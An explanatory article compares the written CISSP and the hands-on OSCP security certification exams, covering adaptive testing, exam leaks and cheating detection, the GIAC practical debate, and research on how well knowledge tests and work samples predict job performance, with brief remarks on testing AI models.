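# Written and practical exams in security certification, and what they suggest for testing AI

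## What do the CISSP and OSCP exams ask candidates to do?

A security certification is a credential that a professional body or company awards to people who meet its conditions, which nearly always include passing an exam. Employers use certifications to screen applicants for jobs that involve protecting computer systems, or attacking them with the owner's permission. The two main kinds of exam are written and practical. A written exam tests what a candidate knows, mostly through multiple-choice questions. In a practical exam, the candidate carries out tasks on working systems, usually within a time limit.

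The best-known written exam is for the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) credential, from the membership body ISC2. The practical exam people most often compare it with is for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) credential, from the training company OffSec. Security professionals disagree about which kind of exam gives employers more useful information. The disagreement now matters outside hiring too, because people who test the cyber abilities of AI models have to choose between asking questions and setting hands-on tasks.

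### The CISSP

The CISSP covers a lot of ground. ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline Summary* lists eight areas of security work, which ISC2 calls domains, and gives each a share of the exam:

| Domain | Share | A topic from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and Risk Management | 16% | Working out what an outage would cost the business |
| Asset Security | 10% | Classifying data by how sensitive it is |
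| Security Architecture and Engineering | 13% | Choosing cryptographic methods |
| Communication and Network Security | 13% | Dividing a network into separate segments |
| Identity and Access Management | 13% | Single sign-on |
| Security Assessment and Testing | 12% | Security audits |
| Security Operations | 13% | Responding to incidents |
| Software Development Security | 10% | Secure coding |

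The topics in the CISSP exam outline range from codes of ethics to fire suppression in server rooms. ISC2 bases the outline on a job task analysis, a study of what working security professionals do, which it repeats regularly. The next outline takes effect on April 15, 2027, according to ISC2's *CISSP* page.

Candidates take the CISSP exam at a test centre and have up to three hours to answer 100 to 150 questions, which allows an average of 72 to 108 seconds per question. Most of the questions are multiple choice. Twenty-five questions don't count towards the score because ISC2 is trying them out for future exams, and candidates can't tell which ones they are.

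The CISSP exam is adaptive, so two people who take it on the same day will see different questions. According to ISC2's *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, everyone starts with a question well below the passing standard. After each answer, the software re-estimates the candidate's ability from all their answers so far and the difficulty of the questions, then picks a question they should have about a 50% chance of getting right. Candidates can't go back and change an answer, because every later question depends on it.

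The 50% target comes from the statistics of testing. In the simplest model of a test, the Rasch model, the chance P of a right answer depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a candidate has probability P of answering a question correctly, the question yields P(1 − P) of information about their ability, θ. This is highest, at 0.25, when P is one half. A question that the candidate has a 95% chance of answering correctly yields less than 0.05, about a fifth as much. Most of the exam time is therefore wasted when the questions are mostly too easy or too hard for the candidate.

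ISC2 applies three rules to decide when to stop and who passes, in this order:

- Once the candidate has answered 100 questions, the exam ends as soon as the software is 95% confident that the candidate's ability lies above or below the pass point.
- If the exam reaches 150 questions without that confidence, the candidate passes if the final estimate is at or above the standard, and fails otherwise.
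- If time runs out first, the final estimate decides in the same way, except that anyone who has answered fewer than 100 questions fails automatically.

Under the Rasch model, the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so 75 scored questions, all perfectly matched to the candidate's ability, give an error of about 0.23 on the model's scale. The 95% interval then extends about 0.45 to either side of the estimate. A candidate 0.45 above the pass point would have a 61% chance of correctly answering a question set at the pass point's difficulty, against 50% for someone at the pass point. With 125 scored questions, the margin shrinks to 0.35. The real exam will be somewhat less precise than this because it must also respect the domain shares and starts with easy questions. Candidates very close to the pass point have close to even odds of passing,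 as on any exam with a cut-off.

The CISSP's passing grade is 700 out of 1,000, on a scale that comes from ISC2's older, non-adaptive exams. For those exams, ISC2 explains, a panel of experts discusses what a minimally competent practitioner must know, rates the difficulty of each question and recommends how many right answers a candidate should need to pass. ISC2 then converts raw scores to a scale on which that number always becomes 700, so 700 doesn't necessarily mean 70% correct. The adaptive exam keeps the same passing standard, but nearly everyone gets about half the questions right, and whether they pass depends on how hard those questions were. Candidates don't see a numerical score. They learn whether they passed and, if they failed, which domains they were weak in. A strong domain can make up for a weak one, so a pass doesn't guarantee competence in all eight.

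Besides passing the exam, CISSP candidates need five years of full-time work, or the part-time equivalent, in at least two of the eight domains, according to ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026). A relevant degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years, but having both still replaces only one. Candidates must then get an endorsement from someone in the industry, pay an annual fee and commit to a code of ethics. People who pass without enough experience can call themselves an Associate of ISC2 and have six years to meet the requirement.

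### The OSCP

In the OSCP exam, candidates connect from home to a private network and have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into machines that OffSec has deliberately left vulnerable. The exam has no multiple-choice questions. OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last updated August 2026) contains the rules.

The OSCP exam has six machines. Three stand alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for then gaining an administrator's control. The other three are linked and worth 40 points in total (10, 10 and 20). They imitate a company network run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across many Windows computers. The candidate starts this set with an ordinary user's name and password, as if someone had already stolen them, and tries to gain control of the whole network.

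Candidates need 70 of 100 points to pass, which requires scoring on both the stand-alone machines and the linked set. The three stand-alone machines are worth only 60 points in total, so a candidate who compromises all three still needs the first machine in the linked set. Completing the linked set alone leaves a candidate 30 points short.

To prove a break-in, the candidate retrieves short text files that OffSec has placed on the machines. An ordinary account can open one kind of file, but only an administrator can open the other. The candidate enters the contents in a control panel, which doesn't show whether they are correct, and takes a screenshot of them that includes the machine's network address. When the time is up, the candidate has another 24 hours to submit a written report, which must describe every step fully enough for a competent reader to repeat the attack. OffSec can give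 zero points for a machine that the candidate broke into but documented badly. The result, pass or fail, arrives within ten business days.

OffSec also bans commercial attack software, programs that carry out attacks automatically, mass vulnerability scanners and AI chatbots during the exam. Candidates may use the ready-made attacks in Metasploit, a popular toolkit, against only one machine of their choice. According to the guide, the exam should test skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which automation would hide.

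A proctor watches throughout the OSCP exam. According to OffSec, the proctor sees the candidate's shared screen and webcam but hears no sound. Candidates can turn the webcam off during breaks, which they need because the exam is long enough to include meals and a night's sleep.

The present OSCP format dates from November 1, 2024. Before then, OffSec explains, candidates had to exploit an unrelated weakness to reach the Active Directory machines, and they earned no points there unless they took over all three. Someone who knew Active Directory well but couldn't exploit that first weakness got zero for that part, the same as someone who knew nothing about it. The new format fixes both problems by giving candidates a user account and awarding partial points. OffSec also dropped the 10 bonus points that candidates could earn beforehand with course exercises, which had let some of them largely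 ignore the Active Directory machines.

Since the same date, everyone who passes receives two credentials, the OSCP and the OSCP+. The OSCP does not expire, but the OSCP+ lapses after three years unless the holder passes a recertification exam, passes another qualifying OffSec exam or completes a continuing education programme. Neither credential requires any experience. OffSec sells two exam attempts to anyone for $1,699, according to its *OSCP+ Standalone Exam* page, and only recommends that candidates first know networking, basic scripting, Linux and Windows.

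### A question and a task

An invented example shows the difference better than the rules do. The usual CISSP question, as the publisher Packt describes it in a study guide, has a short stem and four options, of which exactly one is right. So it might go like this:

> A hospital plans to move its patient records to a cloud provider. What should the security manager do FIRST?
>
> A. Encrypt the records before the transfer
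> B. Classify the records by sensitivity
> C. Ask the provider for its latest audit report
> D. Add a clause on breach notification to the contract

The answer is B. All four options are sensible, but how much encryption, auditing and contractual protection the records need depends on how sensitive they are. Memorising a definition isn't enough to answer the question. But the right answer is on the screen, so a candidate who would never have thought of classifying the records may still recognise it as the best option.

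An OSCP-style task gives the candidate much less to start with, only the address of one machine and the instruction to gain control of it. They have to work out what the machine runs, decide which of perhaps a dozen leads is worth an hour, get in, and then find a way from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Most of what they try will fail, and they can't tell from the screen whether a failed attack is a dead end or needs one more adjustment. Then they have to write up what worked so that a stranger could follow it. Candidates need to know the names of the weaknesses involved, but that is far from enough to complete the task.

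### Two jobs

The CISSP and the OSCP serve different occupations, so the OSCP is not simply the more honest test. ISC2 aims the CISSP at experienced practitioners, managers and executives who design and run an organisation's security programme. The OSCP is mainly for penetration testers, who are authorised to try to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. In the CISSP outline, penetration testing is one of ten entries under one heading ("Conduct security control testing") of the sixth domain, and that whole domain accounts for about 9 to 15 scored questions. A CISSP candidate may well get no question on penetration testing, while the OSCP does not test privacy law or disaster recovery at all.

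ISC2's list of approved credentials reflects the difference between the two exams. To count for a year of the work experience the CISSP requires, a certification must, among other things, match at least two CISSP domains at 90% or better. The OSCP is not among the 25 entries on the list that took effect in April 2026.

The CISSP and OSCP differ in subject and required experience as well as format, so a direct comparison of their holders is hard to interpret. Suppose a consultancy found that its OSCP holders were better penetration testers than its CISSP holders. The practical format might be the reason, but so might the subject, since a multiple-choice exam wholly about penetration testing could have identified the same people. Experience could bias the comparison the other way, because every full CISSP holder has four or five years of work experience and an OSCP holder may have none. A fair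 comparison of formats needs a written and a practical exam about the same job, taken by people with similar backgrounds.

### From knowing to doing

Researchers who study hiring use the broader terms "knowledge test" and "work sample" for these kinds of exam. A knowledge test is any test of what a person knows, such as the CISSP exam. A work sample has the candidate do part of the job under standard conditions. Every practical exam is a work sample for the job it copies, which for the OSCP exam is penetration testing.

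Medicine has a well-known way of ordering such tests, which the medical educator George Miller described in 1990. It has four levels, usually drawn as a pyramid or a ladder. At the lowest level, the doctor *knows* the facts and can state them. At the second, they *know how* to apply the facts to a case on paper. At the third, they *show how* by examining a patient, or an actor trained to play one, in front of an assessor. The top level is what the doctor *does* in ordinary practice.

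The CISSP exam tests the lower two levels. A question that asks for a definition tests whether the candidate knows, and the hospital question tests whether they know how. The OSCP exam tests the third level.

Neither exam reaches the top. The OSCP comes closer, but its candidates have advantages and handicaps that a working penetration tester doesn't. They know that every machine has a way in, because OffSec put one there. If they damage a machine, they can restore it to its original state, up to 48 times in total, whereas a tester who crashes a client's payment system has a serious problem. They never have to agree with a client on what they may attack, or persuade anyone to fix what they found. They also can't use the scanners that professionals use every day. The CISSP requires experience of real work, but how long someone did the work is little evidence of how well they did it.

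How much the missing rung matters is something one can measure. It takes a job performance measure, meaning a record of real work such as supervisors' ratings or output, for people whose test scores are also on file. The correlation between the two is the test's validity coefficient:

r = cov(test score, job performance) / (SD of test scores × SD of job performance)

Here cov is the covariance, which is large when people with high scores also do well at work, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A coefficient of 0 means that the scores have no linear relation to performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. In between, r is the fraction of a candidate's lead on the test to expect at work, with both measured in standard deviations. With a coefficient of 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average on the test will on average be half a standard deviation above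 average at work. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 67% of those in the top half on that test will also be in the top half at work, compared with about 60% for a coefficient of 0.3 and 50% for a coefficient of 0.

The calculation is only as good as the performance record it uses. Supervisors may rate people partly on how much they like them, and the number of weaknesses a penetration tester reports in a year depends a good deal on how careless the clients were.

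## Why did security certification add practical exams to written ones?

The people who argued for practical exams started from the complaint that some certified staff couldn't do the work, and they seldom cited validity coefficients. Practitioners called such staff "paper" certificate holders. The stock example was the paper MCSE, someone who had passed the exams for Microsoft's systems engineer credential but couldn't run a Windows network. One writer on the Security Basics mailing list praised an early hands-on requirement for preventing "paper-MCSE syndrome".

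Some people who hold a certificate but lack practical skill know the material and have never used it. Others memorised the exam without learning the material. There is much better evidence about the second group, because memorising the exam leaves traces in exam data.

### Brain dumps

A brain dump is a collection of real exam questions leaked by past candidates. Certification Magazine (2002) described most brain dumps as not much help, because they had big gaps and some questions lacked their answer options. They later improved. *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* (Do, 2010) cites a 2004 study in which the testing researcher Russell Smith found that the posted questions were "surprisingly accurate" and that most of the question bank was online after about eight months.

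By 2005 some sellers were offering copied exams instead of questions that test takers had remembered. Maynes reports in *Caveon Speaks Out on IT Exam Security* that Caveon, an exam security company, paid $200 that year for one seller's entire stock and received exact copies of more than 500 live exams from over 50 certification programmes. A question costs $300 to $500 to develop, so a 60-question exam costs at least $18,000, and the exams Caveon received had cost their owners more than $9 million. Maynes believes that thieves mostly copy the exam files from computers at test centres and decrypt them.

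Answering speed is one clue to how many candidates use this material. O'Leary and Smith (2013), in *Extending Differential Person and Item Functioning*, studied 8,350 sittings of a large IT certification exam and found 95 candidates who answered all 80 scored questions correctly in a median time of 23 minutes, or about 17 seconds per question. But cheats who know that examiners check timing can slow down to avoid being noticed.

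New questions are harder to get around. Smith and Davis-Becker (2011), in *Detecting Suspect Examinees*, gave 642 candidates 40 scored questions, which had probably leaked, and 25 new ones, which probably hadn't. They estimated each candidate's ability twice, once from each set, and flagged anyone whose two estimates differed by more than three units on the Rasch scale, if chance was a very unlikely explanation. A gap of three units is large. Someone with an even chance on a new question would have a 95% chance on an equally difficult old one. The researchers flagged 124 people, 19% of the total. One of them had scored 40 out of 40 on the old questions and 0 out of 8 on new ones. (AI developers have a similar problem, contamination, when test questions get into a model's training data.)

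Maynes reports a much worse case from 2009. Of 598 people who took a very popular exam, 93% passed, but he inferred from their answers to unscored questions that more than 80% had used brain dumps and that only 7% of the passes were legitimate. Caveon's estimates for three other situations ranged from 35% to 85%, but it has a commercial interest in such findings, and its clients are likely to be programmes that already suspect a problem. O'Leary and Smith flagged only 6.4% of their candidates, using a looser rule than Smith and Davis-Becker's. None of these figures is for the CISSP, although Do lists it among the exams whose questions brain dump sites have offered.

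Leaks also vary in how much they help. In Do's own experiment, casual sharing of questions between test takers raised scores by a small to moderate amount. Complete copies with answers probably help more.

### Do hands-on tasks leak less?

Before practical exams were tried, it was unclear whether leaks would undermine them less than written ones. Candidates might find a task easier to pass on because it is more memorable than a multiple-choice question, but someone who knows the task in advance still has to be able to do it.

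*The Susceptibility of Performance Items to Exposure* (Smith, 2014) covers seven IT certification exams that mixed multiple-choice questions with hands-on tasks. For each question or task, Smith compared the share of available points earned by its first 50 candidates with the share earned by a later 50. On five of the exams, the questions got easier. The tasks stayed about as hard on three of those five and got easier more slowly than the questions on the other two. On the remaining two exams, scores on the questions held steady and scores on the tasks fell.

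Smith also ran a Rasch analysis, in which multiple-choice questions became easier and tasks harder on all seven exams. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method measures each item's difficulty relative to the others. If most of an exam gets easier, a task whose difficulty hasn't changed will look harder. The simulations in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* produced this effect when most of the changing questions became easier. The raw scores are better evidence, but Smith suggests that strong candidates may take a new exam sooner than weak ones, which would lower later scores and hide some of the leakage.

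In the Rasch analysis, multiple-choice questions with a picture or a drag-and-drop screen, which two of the exams included, were more vulnerable to leaks than plain questions or tasks. Smith guesses that this is because they are easy to remember and still have only one right answer. So an exam can look more practical without being harder to cheat on.

Smith's tasks were parts of longer exams. I would not extend his result to whole machines like the OSCP's without more evidence, because a leaked walkthrough of an exam machine might help a candidate a lot. Hands-on tasks also don't stop a candidate from sending someone else, which is one reason to have a proctor. Maynes quotes a newspaper report that Cisco, which makes network equipment and runs a large certification programme, had confirmed that stand-ins took one in 200 of the exams it monitored over eight months to June 2008.

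### The GIAC practical assignment

Practitioners argued most fully about practical requirements when Global Information Assurance Certification (GIAC), the certification arm of the security training company SANS Institute, dropped its own. In its early years, GIAC required candidates to pass exams and write a "practical", a long technical paper that it graded and then published. Candidates wrote the paper in their own time after the course, so it was closer to coursework than to a practical exam.

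GIAC dropped its practical requirement in March 2005. Its director, Stephen Northcutt, gave the reasons in an email to certificate holders, which a reader posted under TaoSecurity's *SANS Ends Practical Requirement for Certifications* (2005). He wrote that the practical took between 30 and 200 hours, and that more than 20,000 people had started the certification process but not found the time to finish. He also wrote that the world was moving to test-based certifications, and that GIAC's would not keep gaining value while the practical blocked 80% of candidates. He promised better exams with scenario-based questions.

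Richard Bejtlich, who writes the TaoSecurity blog and had taught for SANS, suspected that grading had become too much work and that automated exams were more profitable. He also regretted the loss of the published papers, which others in the field had learned from. GIAC planned a new logo to distinguish the new certificates from the "more prestigious" old ones, and Bejtlich took this as an admission that the new ones were worth less.

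Employers also objected to the change. In *GIAC Dilution*, Cuff (2005), a chief technology officer, wrote that he had used GIAC certificates to save time when judging applicants, but could now learn no more from them than from a CISSP. He stood to gain from the change himself, because he had once taken a SANS course but never found time for the practical. He valued the practical because the effort it took kept out people who were in the field for the salary. Berry (2005), a certificate holder in the same discussion, wrote that GIAC was now "just another paper cert".

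Dennis Depp disagreed, in a message that Jenkins (2005) quotes. Depp thought the practical had become so bloated that it measured stubbornness more than knowledge, and he preferred scenario questions. Jenkins replied that security staff have to explain their findings to employers and clients, so GIAC should test writing somewhere, even if only in the exam.

Cuff and Depp both described the effect of requiring up to 200 unpaid hours. The requirement selects for determination, which an employer may well want, and for free time, which has little to do with skill. The FBI expert couldn't finish for lack of time. Neither man offered data on how certificate holders performed at work, so we can't tell from the thread how much of this selection was useful.

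GIAC partly reversed itself within a month. TaoSecurity's *SANS Backtracking on GIAC Changes?* (2005) describes a scheme in which candidates who passed only the exams would get a Silver certificate and those who also wrote a technical paper would get Gold. Registration for Gold opened that July, according to the *Security News* page of the trade site CertCities.com.

GIAC brought back hands-on work with CyberLive, in which candidates carry out tasks on virtual machines (simulated computers) during the exam. GIAC (2020) describes CyberLive as a recent addition to exams that were still mostly multiple choice. Five exams had CyberLive tasks by March 2021, according to GIAC's *Challenge Yourself with CyberLive* (2021), and about 20 had them by late 2025. GIAC has since added Applied Knowledge exams made up entirely of such tasks. The old practical ended because candidates had to find weeks of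 spare time for it. CyberLive avoids that problem by fitting the hands-on work into a supervised exam, but an exam that lasts an afternoon can't include a 200-hour project.

### Ways to combine the two

Other certifiers have combined questions and tasks in different ways:

| Credential | Written part | Practical part | How they fit together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's CCIE Security | A qualifying exam | An eight-hour lab | Candidates must pass the written exam before they can take the lab |
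| CREST's certified tester exams | A written paper | Tasks on test systems | Candidates must pass both |
| EC-Council's Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) | 125 multiple-choice questions in four hours | A six-hour lab exam, available since 2018 | The practical is optional and earns a separate credential |
| CompTIA's Security+ | Mostly multiple-choice questions | A few performance-based questions, such as configuring a simulated firewall | One exam with one pass mark |

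Cisco's arrangement is the oldest. The company launched the CCIE, its expert credential for network engineers, in 1993 and later added a security version. Candidates must pass the written exam before they can take the lab exam. *Cyber Talent Identification and Assessment* (Allen and Herr, 2019) puts the price of the CCIE lab at $1,600 per attempt and the price of the lab for GIAC's expert credential, which also came with a multiple-choice exam, at over $2,400. A cheap written exam that turns away unprepared candidates saves them money and saves the certifier lab time.

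CREST, a body founded in the UK, accredits penetration testing companies and certifies individual testers. Candidates must pass each part of its exam, so they can't make up for weak hands-on skill with wide reading. Security+ allows this because it combines practical tasks and written questions into one score. An employer who sees only "CEH" on a CV can't tell from it whether the applicant has hands-on skill, because the holder may never have taken the practical exam. Employers therefore need to know whether someone can get a certificate without doing well on a practical test, as well as whether the certifier offers one.

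### The case for written exams

Written exams stayed in use through all this for good reasons, and cost is only the most obvious. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) describe the work of building a hands-on assessment in a discussion paper for NICE, a US government programme on the cybersecurity workforce. Their example is "Identify threat tactics and methodologies", one of nearly 30 tasks that the programme's catalogue of security work lists for a single job role. The designers must decide which knowledge and skills the task needs and build a setting in which candidates can show them. They must also choose what to score (the use of tools, say, or the assessment of risk), give each part a weight and check that another expert would give the same marks.

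A multiple-choice exam can touch on all 30 in a morning, whereas the OSCP takes nearly a day to test a narrower set of skills. Scoring is also uniform, since a computer marks every candidate's answers against the same key. A computer can score practical exams too, as it did in Smith's simulations, but only where the designers have foreseen every acceptable solution. If a written report counts towards the result, a person has to read it.

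Written exams can also have a documented link to the job, as the CISSP does through ISC2's job task analysis. Anyone who doubts that a topic belongs on the exam can trace it to that study. A practical exam can start from the same kind of study, but it has to leave out whatever can't be done on an exam machine. But not every written exam has this link. According to Morris and colleagues, most certification tests are developed from market research into the skills employers want.

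Leaks change the cost comparison somewhat. Smith points out that hands-on tasks may repay their higher development costs if they stay usable for longer, but he recommends them only where they suit the purpose of the exam.

### The Pentagon's two-part rule

The US Department of Defense dealt with paper certificates differently. Its Directive 8570, from 2004, and the manual that followed required people in security roles to hold a certification from an approved list. Contractors need qualified staff to win and carry out military work, so a place on the list is valuable to a certifier.

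The list matched certificates to jobs only roughly. Allen and Herr count 28 approved certifications. Any of four met the requirement for the lowest technical level, so an ISC2 certificate in security administration counted the same as CompTIA's Network+, which is about networking. Few of the exams were hands-on. Of the 25 approved certifications in Morris and colleagues' data, only four used any performance-based questions.

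Directive 8140 replaced 8570 in 2015, and a manual issued in February 2023 set out the new qualification rules, which have two main parts. The foundational qualification shows that someone has the basic knowledge for a role, and people can earn it through education, training or a certification. To earn the residential qualification, they must then show at work that they can do the job in the department's own environment.

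A certificate now counts only towards the foundational part, even if it came from a practical exam as demanding as the OSCP. This division of labour seems right to me. An exam is an easy way to establish that a newcomer knows enough to start, and a supervisor can then watch them work on the systems they will look after. But the supervisor's judgement depends on their skill, and it is much harder to standardise than a test.

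### How common is practical testing?

Practical exams get a lot of attention but are still fairly rare. Morris and colleagues reviewed 339 certifications from a public roadmap of the field and classified fewer than 10% of them as using performance assessment. The share was about 4% at beginner level, 9% at intermediate level and 5% at expert level.

The green paper also reports that 31% of expert-level certifications have performance-based questions, which appears to contradict this. The equivalent figure at beginner level is 13.3%. The two sets of figures probably count different things. Morris and colleagues recorded whether each certification used multiple-choice questions, performance-based assessment or a mixture, but they don't define the percentages precisely. The numbers make sense if the lower expert-level figure covers exams that are essentially hands-on and the 31% also includes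 written exams with some hands-on tasks. On that reading, about two of the 44 expert-level certifications are essentially practical, and about 12 more include some hands-on questions.

The counts have other limitations. The green paper lists 105 beginner, 171 intermediate and 44 expert certifications, a total of 320, which leaves 19 of the 339 unaccounted for. The researchers assigned the levels by their own judgement. They also counted each certification once, however many people hold it. CompTIA alone had issued over two million certificates by 2019, according to Allen and Herr, and it has been adding performance-based questions across its range. The share of certificate holders who have faced at least one hands-on question could therefore be much higher than the share of certifications that include one.

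Employers don't usually test hands-on skills themselves. In a survey for the same green paper, 76% of 60 respondents said their organisation set no hands-on task when hiring. The respondents were all alumni of one college who had volunteered, so the figure is only a rough guide. The 14 or so whose organisations did set a task all said it had helped them find qualified people, but they couldn't know how the applicants they rejected would have done.

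## Across occupations, which predicts job performance better?

Psychologists have compared test scores with job performance for over a century, mostly in jobs very different from security. A single study is usually too small to settle much, so they rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. For more than twenty years the standard reference was *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. It reported validity coefficients of 0.54 for work samples and 0.48 for job knowledge tests, which cover what someone needs to know for one particular job. People arguing for practical exams could cite the higher figure for work samples.

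More recent estimates reverse the order. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the earlier meta-analyses and estimated validity at 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates. Some of them are below, along with the value that validity should exceed in 90% of settings.

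| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Lowest tenth fall below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Knowledge tests and work samples both remain among the best predictors of job performance. Years of experience barely predict it, which raises doubts about how much ISC2's five-year experience requirement adds to the CISSP exam.

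### What the coefficients mean

The percentages given earlier for coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 come from a formula. If test scores and job performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, someone who scores above the median has this probability of also performing above the median:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula for P comes from geometry. In standard units, performance equals r times the test score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent part that the test misses. If we plot each person's score against that part, the points form a round cloud. People with above-median scores fill half of it, an angle of π. Those who also perform above the median fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and P is that angle divided by π.

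Someone who scores above the median on the knowledge test, which has a coefficient of 0.40, has a 63% probability of being an above-median performer. For the work sample, with a coefficient of 0.33, the probability is 61%. Among 100 people who scored above the median, an employer would therefore find about two more above-median performers by using the knowledge test instead of the work sample. Even the old coefficient of 0.54 gives a probability of only 68%.

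A modest coefficient can still be useful at the extremes. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) contains an invented example of 400 workers with a coefficient of 0.40. Of the 100 with low scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. But 2 of the low scorers are superior performers, whom an employer screening by the test would reject.

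### How range restriction hides part of a correlation

The estimates in the table are corrected correlations. Researchers first correct for errors in the record of performance, which usually consists of supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so even a perfect test couldn't correlate perfectly with one supervisor's ratings. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, the average that Sackett and colleagues used, an observed correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.40.

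The correction for range restriction has caused much more argument. Suppose a firm tests all its applicants, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15. It hires only the top half, so the employees' scores have a standard deviation of only about 9. A year later, the firm compares those scores with the employees' performance ratings and finds a correlation of 0.30.

That figure understates what the test did for the firm. The people whose low scores would have gone with poor work never joined, so their performance isn't in the data. Among the people who remain, differences in score are small and other causes of good or bad work dominate. To estimate the correlation among all applicants, the firm can use the standard correction for this situation, known as Thorndike's Case II:

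corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees'. In the example, U is 15/9, or about 1.67, so the numerator is 0.50 and the denominator is √1.16, or about 1.08. The corrected correlation is 0.46, about 50% larger than the one the firm observed.

### Why the old corrections looked too large

The invented firm tested applicants and waited to see how they performed, which makes its study *predictive*. In a *concurrent* study, researchers test existing employees and compare their scores with their current performance. Those employees were hired some other way, such as through an interview or a different test. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent.

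Few studies report the standard deviation among applicants, and nearly all that do are predictive studies. Earlier meta-analyses usually applied the average U from those few studies to every study. Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but think this use of it is wrong. If employers didn't use the test to decide whom to hire, hiring will have narrowed the range of scores only slightly, and a large correction will overstate the test's validity.

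A calculation shows how slight the narrowing can be. Let q be the correlation between the test and whatever the firm really used to hire, and let k be the share of the variance in that hiring measure that selection removes. If everything follows the bell curve, k is 0.64 when the firm hires the top half and 0.83 when it hires the top tenth. Employees' test scores then have this fraction of the applicants' standard deviation:

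√(1 − k × q²)

When the correlation q is 0.5, which Sackett and colleagues consider near the upper end of what occurs in practice, the standard deviation falls by only 8% if the firm hires half its applicants and by 11% if it hires a tenth. A 23% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.7 and hiring only one applicant in ten. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating the restriction, an approach they call the principle of conservative estimation.

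### What critics say

Critics replied that conservative estimates are still biased. Not knowing how much applicants' scores varied doesn't show that hiring left the range of scores unchanged. Some concurrent studies also re-check tests that employers already use to hire, so the staff in them are a restricted group. Some older meta-analyses found about the same validity in concurrent and predictive studies, which would be surprising if range restriction were severe in one type and negligible in the other.

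Sackett and colleagues agree, in their reply to a critique by Oh, Le and Roth, that range restriction can matter in some concurrent studies. But they find it implausible that, in the average study, hiring was very selective and the hiring method was very strongly linked to the test.

The critics have a point, because hiring can weaken a correlation more than the change in standard deviation suggests. Suppose a test correlates 0.40 with performance among applicants, but the firm ignores it and hires the top half by interview. The interview correlates 0.5 with the test and 0.4 with performance. Among those hired, the standard deviation of test scores is still 92% of what it was among applicants, but the test's correlation with performance drops to 0.31 because the interview has already removed many of the people who would have done badly on both. If the interview correlates 0.3 with each, the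 drop is only to 0.36. So the 2022 estimates are probably somewhat low, even if the 1998 ones were too high. Sackett and colleagues themselves advise telling clients that an uncorrected figure is likely to be an underestimate.

Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower estimates but thinks it is dubious to use corrected validities to select people at all.

This dispute is mainly about tests of general mental ability and matters less for comparing knowledge tests with work samples. Larger corrections would raise both figures, and would restore the 1998 order only if they raised the figure for work samples by more. There was also earlier evidence that 0.54 was too high. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) concluded that work samples predicted performance less well than people had thought.

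### How much weight can the new order bear?

Job knowledge tests predict job performance slightly better than work samples on average, but the validity of both varies a good deal from one setting to another. In the middle 80% of settings, validity runs from about 0.23 to 0.57 for knowledge tests and from about 0.21 to 0.45 for work samples. If validity follows a bell curve for both methods, a randomly chosen knowledge test would have higher validity than a randomly chosen work sample about two times in three. A well-made work sample could easily predict better than a mediocre knowledge test for the same job.

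The variation comes partly from the quality of the test and partly from how closely its content matches what the employer later counts as good work. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that this match explains much of the variation. They cite research in which judgement tests about dealing with people predicted results in medical schools that emphasised patient care but not in those that emphasised basic science.

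The choice of participants could also favour knowledge tests. Because concurrent studies are so common, the 0.40 probably comes mainly from people already in the job, who have had time to learn from it and have little reason to cheat. Applicants have more reason to cheat, and certification candidates can buy brain dumps, which are collections of leaked questions. If these raise some people's scores without improving their work, the same test will predict performance less well in a real certification programme than in a study of volunteers.

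The comparison also depends on how job performance is measured. Supervisors who rate employees mostly see their work on ordinary days, which depends on effort and reliability as well as skill. A work sample shows what someone can do for a few hours with an examiner watching. Psychologists call these *typical* and *maximum* performance, and a test of one may predict the other only moderately. Murphy (2023), in *Interpreting validity evidence*, says that ratings often have an uncertain relationship to how effective people are. He also thinks the search for the single best predictor is largely pointless, because employers nearly always combine several.

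Even with better ratings, the two averages would come from different studies of different workers in different jobs. The US military avoided this problem by giving both kinds of test to the same people, on a very large scale.

### The military's two tests of the same job

In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that it had been mis-scoring its entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), for four years and had enlisted about 250,000 people who would not normally have qualified. Congress wanted to know how this had affected performance. According to the National Research Council, whose committee reviewed the research that followed, the link between entrance scores and performance turned out to be "more assumed than empirically established".

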